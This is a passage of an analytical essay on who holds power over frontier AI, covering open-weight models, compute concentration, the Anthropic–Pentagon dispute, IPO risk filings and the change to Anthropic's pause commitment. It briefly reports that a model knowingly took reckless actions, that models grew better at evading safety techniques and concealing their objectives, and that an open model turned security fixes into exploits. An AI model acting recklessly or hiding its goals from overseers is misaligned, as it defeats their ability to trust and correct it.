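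Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it makes chips and can sell them to anyone who runs a free model. In August 2025 it accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", in a statement to Fortune (2025). According to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Outlines its Position on Open-Weight AI* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta later backed an industry letter opposing broad restrictions on open-weight models, and Anthropic didn't sign it.

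Mandatory testing of open-weight models is the most disputed issue, because its effect depends on what a model must do to pass. Amodei says that such models are very hard to fit with guardrails and that nobody can withdraw them after release. If the test required safeguards that users can't remove, the most capable open models would probably all fail, and the test would amount to a ban on them. He wants testing to determine whether these models are riskier and what could make them safer, but his critics would be right to ask who writes the test.

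However, some of the danger is real, and not all the evidence for it comes from Anthropic. The research group Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each (*Open-weight models*, entry for October 2026).

OpenAI's record fits the capture theory poorly. It opposed SB 1047, arguing that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. Its president, Greg Brockman, was a founding donor to Leading the Future, a political group that began with more than $100 million and campaigns against strict state AI laws. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. If strict rules mainly protected the leading companies, OpenAI's president would have little reason to pay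 for a campaign against them. He may expect the rules to cost OpenAI more than they would cost its competitors.

A company's warnings about danger can also hurt its own business. In June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Ng reports that Anthropic then switched Fable off for all users worldwide. The restriction was temporary, but it led Britain to study how losing access to American models would affect the country. Ng thinks Anthropic's talk of danger made the order more likely. If he is right, the warnings lost the company customers, at least for a while.

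Kahn replies to Sacks that regulation and competition often coexist, as in San Francisco, which has food safety rules and more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is limited because training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, far more than opening a restaurant. But that expense also weakens Sacks's argument, because the cost of paperwork is small by comparison. If rules do keep challengers out, it will more likely be by delaying or forbidding releases. Sacks does warn of long queues of models waiting for approval.

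### Did the companies speed up the race?

Some writers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum share Anthropic's fears about AI but think the company has made the feared outcome more likely. In their view, each capable new developer gives the others a reason to hurry. A safety-minded developer may speed up the race even more, because it can recruit people and raise money that would otherwise have stayed out.

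The evidence that a safety-focused company has helped concentrate power is strongest for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) traces the investment boom to the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, and reports that Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled the following year. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so Google might have started a similar boom a little later, though nobody can say how much later.

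Anthropic showed real restraint in the spring of 2022, when it had a model and chose not to release it, but that is weaker evidence about what followed. Its annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and in April it signed large new deals for computing power with Amazon and Google. Some of Anthropic's customers would otherwise have bought from OpenAI or Google. Even so, such fast growth very likely showed rivals how much money there is to make, and so sped them up.

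Anthropic's defence is that it can influence how its competitors behave. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts a safety practice and customers, employees or regulators then press its competitors to match it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous, in September 2023. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with a similar document in May 2024.

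The order of events fits Amodei's account, but the British government had also asked leading companies to set out their safety policies before a summit in November 2023, so they might have written similar policies without Anthropic's example. Publishing a policy also demands fairly little of a company. It would be stronger evidence if a competitor had held back a finished model because Anthropic had done so first. That is a lot to ask, Saeri and colleagues explain, because a developer that slows down bears the whole competitive disadvantage while everyone shares the benefit.

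Amodei gives a more recent example. In early 2026, he says, most of the industry wanted to block state regulation and had no apparent federal plan to replace it, but by August the Trump administration was reportedly moving toward tests before release. Anthropic's advocacy may have contributed to this change, and so may alarm at what the models could do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two models released that April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If those jumps changed officials' minds, Anthropic contributed to the move toward regulation partly by building one of the models that alarmed them.

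Anthropic's other argument for taking part, that safety researchers need frontier models, has also weakened. In 2021 an outsider had almost no way to study the inner workings of a near-frontier model. Now anyone with enough hardware can download a model that is some months behind the frontier. Outside groups such as METR and AISI also tested Mythos 5, so building a frontier model isn't the only way to study one. But they needed Anthropic's permission, and downloaded weights don't show how a model changed during training. When Anthropic's own researchers studied the inner workings of Mythos 5, they found signs that it recognised some of its reckless actions as transgressions while carrying them out. A company that never trained frontier models would have trouble checking them for such signs.

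### Who would hold the power without them?

In his August post, Amodei wrote that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power", for reasons unrelated to regulation. He based this on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more computing power. He argued that open-weight models help a little but "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips".

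If anyone could download a model that does the work of a good programmer, a company with a million chips would still have far more power than someone with one server. The person could run a few copies of the model, while the company could run an enormous number around the clock and use the profits to buy more chips.

Ownership of AI hardware is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5%. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all of their computing power, so neither is among the big owners. Amodei described the companies with the most chips as "roughly the frontier labs plus maybe hardware providers", which is nearly backwards if he meant ownership.

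If he meant use, his description fits better, though not yet very well. Epoch roughly estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Together with xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta, they probably still used less than half. The rest ran smaller developers' models, recommendation systems and much else, so others had room to run open-weight models at scale.

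That room may shrink. In Epoch's illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Epoch doubts that they could grow so fast for so long without an economic transformation, but the rising share supports Amodei's view.

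Few companies have frontier models. In late May 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta each had a model scoring at least 155 on Epoch AI's capability index. Models from the Chinese developers Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai scored about 150 to 152. Epoch calculated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

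How far open models lag behind closed ones varies by skill and by who measures it. In hacking, AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten in earlier tests, while Epoch put it at six to seven months in October. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found an earlier version of GLM significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) observes that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. This concession is notable because Interconnects is the newsletter of Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher who called Anthropic's hidden limits "appalling". These comparisons also mostly use released models, so the gap between open models and what the leading companies have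 in-house can be wider. Anthropic, for example, had Mythos Preview by April 2026 but released no model of that class to the general public until June.

Still, a lag of a few months counts against the hardware argument. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used about eleven times as much computation in training, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. If the estimates are roughly right, a company with far fewer chips nearly caught up in under six months.

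Amodei would probably attribute much of this to distillation, which he says lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. If he is right, the open models depend partly on the closed ones and would fall further behind if distillation stopped. If Chinese developers have mostly found better methods of their own, chips matter less at this stage than he thinks. Either way, catching up with last year's model takes much less hardware than building the leading one or serving hundreds of millions of users.

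If Anthropic and OpenAI disappeared, the chips they rent would still belong mostly to a few very large companies. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and has a frontier laboratory, which is roughly the situation Altman wanted to prevent in 2015. Anthropic and OpenAI spread power out in the sense that they gave customers two strong alternatives to Google. But without the boom that OpenAI started, the chips' owners might have bought far fewer of them, and AI might give its controllers less power today.

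The hardware argument explains why only a few companies can train a model like Fable, but not why Anthropic refused to let customers use Fable to build training systems. Anthropic chose that policy and changed part of it within two days. If Amodei is right that hardware will keep the number of frontier companies small, such choices matter more, because a customer who objects to one company's terms will have few alternatives.

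## Who should hold authority over powerful AI?

If only a few organisations can build the most capable AI, someone has to decide what they may do with it. People give five main answers, though many combine two or more.

| Who should hold authority | Who decides | Who can remove the decider | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies, under the law | Chief executives and boards | Boards, and whoever elects them | Profit outweighs the public's interest |
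| Companies and governments together | Companies, within limits that governments set | Boards remove executives, and voters remove governments | The stronger partner bullies the weaker one, or neither takes responsibility |
| One state-led or allied project | The leading government | That country's voters | The project has no rival to check it |
| Many builders with open models | Anyone who can train or run a model | Nobody | Misuse that nobody can stop |
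| The public | Legislatures, referendums or citizens' assemblies | Voters | Decisions come too late, or bind only one country |

### Private companies, under the law

Private companies make most of the decisions about powerful AI today, and answer to courts and regulators if they break the law. Sam Altman favors a version of this arrangement that leaves much of the choice to customers. Explaining how OpenAI's approach to strict guardrails differs from Anthropic's, he told Politico in October that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for having agency (Austin, 2026, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*).

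Countries make a similar trade when they accept a certain number of road deaths because people want to drive. But legislatures set the speed limits, and Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to set the equivalent for AI. Giving users more agency doesn't mean that the people at risk have agreed to that risk, because the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used ChatGPT.

Amodei doesn't claim a mandate either. In September 2026, Bolt reported that he was uncomfortable with private companies building AI (*Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, 2026). In late November, Bolt reported Amodei's admission that "no one" had elected him, and presented him as explaining why voters shouldn't decide AI's future (*Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, 2026).

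The usual worry about private control is commercial pressure. Fortune (2025) quotes Amodei as saying, "We’re under an incredible amount of commercial pressure." Jacob Coxon, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, decided within months that no company could do this work safely, according to a reporter who recounted their conversation on PBS NewsHour in September 2026. The reporter added that Coxon wasn't criticising Anthropic in particular.

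Companies have competitors, which governments mostly don't, at least within their own borders. Customers who dislike one company's rules can switch to another, though only a few companies offer the most capable models. Replacing a company's leader is harder. Anthropic's board can dismiss Amodei, but he and six co-founders control most of the general votes. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he returned five days later.

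### Companies and governments together

In September 2026 a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether he would give up Anthropic's technology to the government. He said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", then added that he didn't know about handing it over. He wanted "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance" from elected governments. He feared that one government acting alone "could abuse this technology just as easily as a single company".

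Lovely (2026), a journalist, quotes this exchange in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* and objects to the timetable. Amodei told CBS that joint governance would be "the work of years", but he has written that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. Lovely concludes that Amodei would never accept being fully subordinate to any government. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, but Amodei's answer to CBS did leave open who would prevail if a company and the governments disagreed.

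The American government's dealings with AI companies in September 2026 show how uneasy such a partnership can be. According to Austin, President Trump first threatened the companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development, then invited their leaders to the White House to sign the voluntary accord. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), attended the signing and revealed the next morning that his agency was already investigating several of the signatories. Days later Trump appointed him to the task force that manages the government's relations with the same companies.

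Austin thinks this lets the administration choose which cooperation to approve and which to prosecute. Joint governance might work better under a statute that fixed each side's powers, which is roughly what the bills in Congress attempt. But in this episode the government was the partner demanding speed, which undermines the common assumption that involving the government makes AI development more cautious.

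### One allied project

The most detailed plan for a single project is a public-private partnership led by the United States. Belfield (2024), a researcher at Cambridge, proposes it in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* as one of four institutions for governing AI, alongside domestic regulation, an international inspection agency and an agreement to restrict the most advanced chips to countries that accept inspection. Belfield suggests partners such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, along with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

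The project would grow in steps:

1. The governments agree on a pilot and place an advance order for the next generation of AI chips.
2. The project builds a computing cluster, probably in the United States, and trains a frontier model there under strict security, with risk assessments throughout.
3. If the pilot goes well, the partners repeat the process on a larger scale with each new generation of chips, roughly every one or two years.
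4. Chipmakers sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps only to the project. Private companies can join it, build on its models, or train smaller ones on older chips.
5. The project opens itself to some monitoring by rivals such as China, to reassure them that it isn't a threat.

Supporters of joint AI research often compare it to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Belfield prefers a comparison with the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States developed with allies and private contractors, because frontier AI has military uses and spies would want to steal the technology. He notes that the F-35 programme is notorious for running late and over budget.

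Belfield ranks private, national and allied AI projects on seven qualities. He puts private projects last on legitimacy, security and safety, and first only on feasibility. A purely national project comes first on security, but last on peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. The allied project comes first on the other five qualities and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

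He argues against a national project partly because it would be easier to keep secret. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, hid its funding from Congress and even from the vice president. A president would find it much harder to hide a dangerous plan from a dozen allies and their parliaments.

But Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions, after notifying or consulting its allies, because voting would risk deadlock. Dissatisfied allies could complain or leave. Losing the Netherlands or Taiwan would hurt the project, since the chip supply depends on companies there, though Belfield doubts that Asian allies who rely on American defence would leave. This arrangement weakens the project's claim to be the most legitimate of the three, because Dutch voters, for example, would help pay for it but couldn't vote out the person running it.

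Belfield admits that his plan would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". He argues in its defence that rising costs are already leaving only a handful of companies at the frontier, and he says the plan would need strong oversight by Congress and the courts. Still, going from four projects to one is a bigger change than it may seem, because someone refused by one of four projects can try the other three.

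The plan also assumes that progress depends mainly on increasing computing power. Belfield says the plan becomes much less compelling if better algorithms can substitute for more computing power. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with far less computing power, which suggests they might.

### Many builders with open models

Supporters of open models would rather have no central authority. They share Konwinski's view that more people working on the best systems will find more of the errors.

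The strongest evidence for this view comes from June 2026, when one order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off Fable for every user worldwide. Nobody can switch off a model that people have already downloaded. A hospital in Britain or a laboratory in India that ran its own copy could have kept using it.

The main argument against releasing models openly is that if one turns out to be good at attacking banks, no court order or election can recall the copies. Open release also doesn't make hardware any less concentrated, and Belfield argues that universities, start-ups and open-source groups can't afford frontier training. In practice, a few companies would probably still have models a year ahead of the ones many people could download.

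### The public

Lovely and Austin both think the public should decide. Austin asks how to govern AI and wants any arrangement to be representative, transparent and accountable. But Lovely argues that AI leaders want to build AI that can replace human labour, and that "any legitimate democratic process would start with deciding whether to build it".

On 25 November Amodei wrote on X that AI needed "to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". In reply, Lovely asked whether any country's public would vote for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He suggested a referendum, or a citizens' assembly, in which a group of ordinary people hears evidence and makes recommendations.

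Lovely quotes an Axios story about Anthropic. According to the story's sources, it was common inside the company to think that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. That would be a sixth answer to the question of who should hold authority. Amodei responded to the story by calling it absurd to suggest that he believed in surrendering free will to AI systems.

Companies have consulted the public on a small scale. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its values. Lovely argues that the exercise was little more than market research because Anthropic could ignore the result. This criticism is right about who held authority. In February 2026 Amodei said that representative governments might one day have input into the constitution, but that he wouldn't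 do it "today because the legislative process is so slow".

Austin cites two polls to show that the public wants more control:

- A Wall Street Journal poll found that 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, and that 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could catch up.
- A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

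Austin's article, published on 12 October 2026, calls the Quinnipiac poll recent but gives no field dates for either poll. It quotes only part of Quinnipiac's question and none of the Journal's, which makes the results harder to interpret. For instance, a pause on data centres would appeal to people who care mainly about their electricity bills. At least 6% of the Journal's respondents must have wanted a pause but not immediate federal regulation, which is odd because someone would have to enforce the pause.

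The figures are good evidence that most Americans want more caution. They are weaker evidence for Lovely's claim that voters would reject AGI outright, and they don't show whom people would trust to decide. Voters also elected the president who threatened companies for slowing down. Anyone who wants the public to decide has to say whether that means the elected government or the majority in an opinion poll, because in 2026 the two disagreed.

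### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each demanded

The question of who should hold authority over powerful AI was the subject of a lawsuit in 2026. The fullest account of the lawsuit is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which AI kills without human control. In July 2025, with both prohibitions in place, the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

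That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude too unreliable for lethal decisions, and argued that AI made surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If so, limiting the Pentagon to lawful uses would not protect Americans much from surveillance.

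Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If he refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would either label Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first measure would have treated Anthropic as a threat to national security, and the second as essential to it. Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

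On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and added that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI had its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

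### A company overriding a government, or a government punishing a company?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The elected president and the people he appoints answer for the country's defence, and Congress decides what surveillance is legal. If each supplier could add its own conditions, soldiers would have to follow rules that no voter had approved. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. By his account, the Pentagon was disputing who sets the limits and had no plan to cross them.

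Some of what Anthropic did, or reportedly did, made the fear of a veto more reasonable. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer warned at a hearing in May of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

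Anthropic's supporters answer that declining to sell something is different from giving orders. The Pentagon kept all its legal powers and could buy from OpenAI the same day. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, among others. The punitive measures against Anthropic alarmed them. The company estimated that these measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

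The two sides are largely describing different periods of the dispute. Until 27 February, a company was insisting on conditions that its customer didn't want, but from then on the customer was using state powers against the company's other business. Even some of the Pentagon's defenders accept part of this distinction. "A company may criticize the government and decline its business," wrote Thayer (2026) in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the designation. He objected to suppliers who take the business and still keep control over lawful military uses.

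### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic filed its case, and the government appealed. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process.

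Lin's reasoning depended on evidence that Anthropic could not interfere with a model the military was using. Michael had warned that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. But once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what users ask it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Lin also cited an email in which Michael told Amodei, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

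The judge rejected one of Anthropic's arguments, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the Pentagon was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which heard the challenge under the other law, ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had good reason to fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military work that the Pentagon considered "contractually authorized and necessary" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). During the hearing, he and Judge Neomi Rao had dwelt on how unpredictable AI models are. Unpredictability is a weak reason for singling out Anthropic, since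 every frontier model is unpredictable, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

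The two courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had good reason to call Anthropic a security risk, but neither said that the Pentagon had to keep using Claude or accept Anthropic's conditions. Only Lin ruled on the wider ban, which covered civilian agencies and contractors' unrelated business, and she found it illegal.

### How the other answers would have changed the dispute

Under joint governance, Anthropic and the Pentagon would have needed someone to break the tie. Amodei prefers a combination of governments, but the United States seems very unlikely to let its allies decide how its military uses AI.

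Under Belfield's allied project, the American government would have had final authority from the start. No supplier could have refused its demands, and the officials who demanded "all lawful uses" would have run the only frontier project in the alliance. With a capable open model, the Pentagon could have removed any safeguards itself without negotiating. Neither arrangement would have protected Americans from surveillance more than the law already did.

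Those who want the public to decide would say that Congress should have passed clear rules on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei's conditions would then have mattered much less. He had to rely on a contract partly because he thought the law was out of date.

### Is a government or a company easier to correct?

Voters can remove a government, and courts can block its actions within weeks, as Lin did. But in April the court in Washington refused Anthropic's request for a temporary halt. It was unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". Courts tend to defer to governments most when national security is at stake, which is also when powerful AI would be most tempting to misuse.

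Nobody outside a company can vote out its chief executive, but customers can switch to a competitor. The Pentagon found another supplier within hours, so if Anthropic's conditions were a mistake, they were easy to correct. That depends on having several suppliers of similar quality. If one company were two years ahead of the rest, its refusal would come much closer to the veto that Hegseth described, and the case for government control would be stronger.

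A single national or allied project would be the hardest to correct, because it would have a government's powers and no competitor. Belfield replies that allies, companies and investors inside the project would all demand explanations. But most of them could do little except leave if a president were determined to ignore them.

### Is there time to ask people?

Amodei thinks legislatures are too slow for some decisions about AI, and he has a point, because a company can release several new models while Congress debates one bill. Holding a referendum on each model would also be impractical.

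Voters or a legislature could decide in advance who may halt a release, or whether a company may let AI systems build their successors without human supervision, so they wouldn't need to approve each model. These questions change more slowly than the models do. People have also created some of the urgency around AI decisions. The Pentagon and Anthropic had been negotiating for months when Hegseth set a three-day deadline, and companies choose how fast they develop new models. Anyone who says there is no time for consultation should explain why slowing down to allow it would be worse. Amodei's answer is that authoritarian governments might take the lead, but he also wrote in September that the world needs the ability to slow AI progress deliberately.

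### Does spreading AI out make misuse harder to stop?

Keeping powerful AI in a few hands helps prevent misuse if the people misusing it are criminals or terrorists. A company that controls access to its model can cut off a customer who is planning a cyberattack, but the developer of an open model can't. The best argument for restricting control is that if a future model made it easy to create a biological weapon, one irresponsible user among millions might be enough to cause a disaster.

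Belfield also counts it as misuse when the people who control AI use it to concentrate power or erode democracy. Distributing AI widely helps protect against this, because the victims have capable systems too and no single official can cut them off. People's views on open models therefore depend a good deal on whether they fear a lone attacker more than their own government.

Keeping a model closed does little to stop misuse by a powerful customer. Anthropic can monitor ordinary users and block some of their requests. It has no such control over the versions of Claude it gives the Pentagon, where its ban on mass surveillance was only a term in the contract.

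## How are leaders' public statements checked against what their companies do?

When a chief executive promises to be careful, outsiders can only compare the promise with what they learn about the company's conduct, mostly from securities filings, court cases, journalists and watchdog groups. The public has no contract with Anthropic or OpenAI to cite, whereas the Pentagon and Anthropic could each cite the wording of their contract during their dispute.

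### What a prospectus can prove

People who buy newly listed shares can sue the company if its registration statement contained a false claim that mattered to investors, or was misleading because it left something out. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can be liable too, unless they took reasonable care to check the facts. Amodei takes a smaller legal risk when he publishes an essay, because shareholders who sued over it would generally have to show that he misled them knowingly or recklessly.

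No official vouches for a prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *S-1* has the usual notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged whether the document is accurate or adequate. Checking often starts when someone sues, usually after the share price has fallen.

The list of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing was unusually long. Mills (2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*) put it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also listed "political backlash" against its views on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

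Shareholders can't easily accuse a company of hiding a risk that it disclosed, so lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of. The length of the list is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Specific admissions are better evidence. In one that seems unlikely to win customers, Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

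Mowshowitz thought that, in the same filing, Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. This may be partly because the law requires companies to disclose the risks that investors face. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI companies should also have to write a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else.

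### Courts, reporters and graders

Witnesses who lie under oath can go to prison, and opposing lawyers can question them. Lawsuits also reveal documents that people wrote for their colleagues. Without Musk's case against OpenAI, outsiders would know much less about the founders' private plans to become less open, or about the two delays that Zico Kolter's committee requested. But each side shows the documents that help it, and a jury answers only the legal questions it is given.

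Journalists can investigate things that no lawsuit or filing covers, often by talking to employees who would risk their jobs by speaking openly. Readers then have to trust the reporter's judgement of people they can't identify. Reports based on the public record can also mislead if they leave out a date. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill, and links to a story from July 2024. That was roughly fair in July, but in August, after lawmakers had amended the bill, Anthropic told California's governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

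Watchdog groups do the most systematic checking. Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI's commitments one at a time, so a reader can reject one finding and keep the rest. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for slower and safer AI development, grades whole companies in its AI Safety Index. It gathers public evidence and companies' survey answers on 35 indicators, and a panel of outside experts uses them to assign letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

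These grades measure how good a company's safety practices look to the panel, not whether the company keeps its promises. A company that promised very little could keep every promise and still get a D. The December grades also came two months before the biggest change any of these companies has made to a safety promise.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023 sorted models by level of danger and set safeguards for each level. The company said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models advanced faster than the safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage.

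This promise required Anthropic to stop a training run, or not start one, whenever its safeguards weren't ready, regardless of what competitors were doing. Anthropic never announced that it had reached that point, and it dropped the promise on 24 February 2026, so nobody outside the company saw the promise tested.

The table compares the texts, using Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the AI governance research centre GovAI, and the summary in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

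| | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready for the next level | Pause development and deployment | No general commitment to pause |
| Status of the safeguards | Conditions for going further | Some are now recommendations to the whole industry |
| Other main promises | Appoint a responsible officer and update the policy regularly | Publish a safety roadmap with nonbinding goals, issue regular risk reports, and get outside review in some cases |

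Version 3.0 also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. TIME reported in February that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A pause was supposed to depend on the state of the safeguards under the old policy, but it now also depends on whether the leaders think Anthropic is ahead of its competitors.

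Anthropic said the industry had not reached the agreement on risks that the company had once hoped for. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed "heightened competition" and weak regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

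People disagree about whether a pause by one company would backfire. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's reasoning ignores how others would react to a pause. After Mythos appeared, the head of Germany's information security agency called for a German AI safety institute. Governments might react more strongly if the leading company stopped work out of fear of its own models. This is a plausible guess about politics, but a company that guessed wrong would have given up its lead for nothing.

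It is harder for Anthropic to explain what changed, since it had competitors in 2023 too, and its promise to pause mattered only because they might not. Its best answer is that it expected the RSP to help bring about shared rules, and after two and a half years the policy hadn't done so. Changing its mind for that stated reason isn't lying. To show that the promise was dishonest, a critic would need evidence that Anthropic's leaders already expected in 2023 to abandon it, comparable to Sutskever's early email about OpenAI's openness. Nobody appears to have produced such evidence.

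People did rely on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), though. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the change to the policy, concedes that it had been easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP did bind the company. He said they had presented it as the firm commitment, in contrast to vaguer promises about not advancing AI capabilities. If his account is right, the employees misled him, but they may have believed what they told him.

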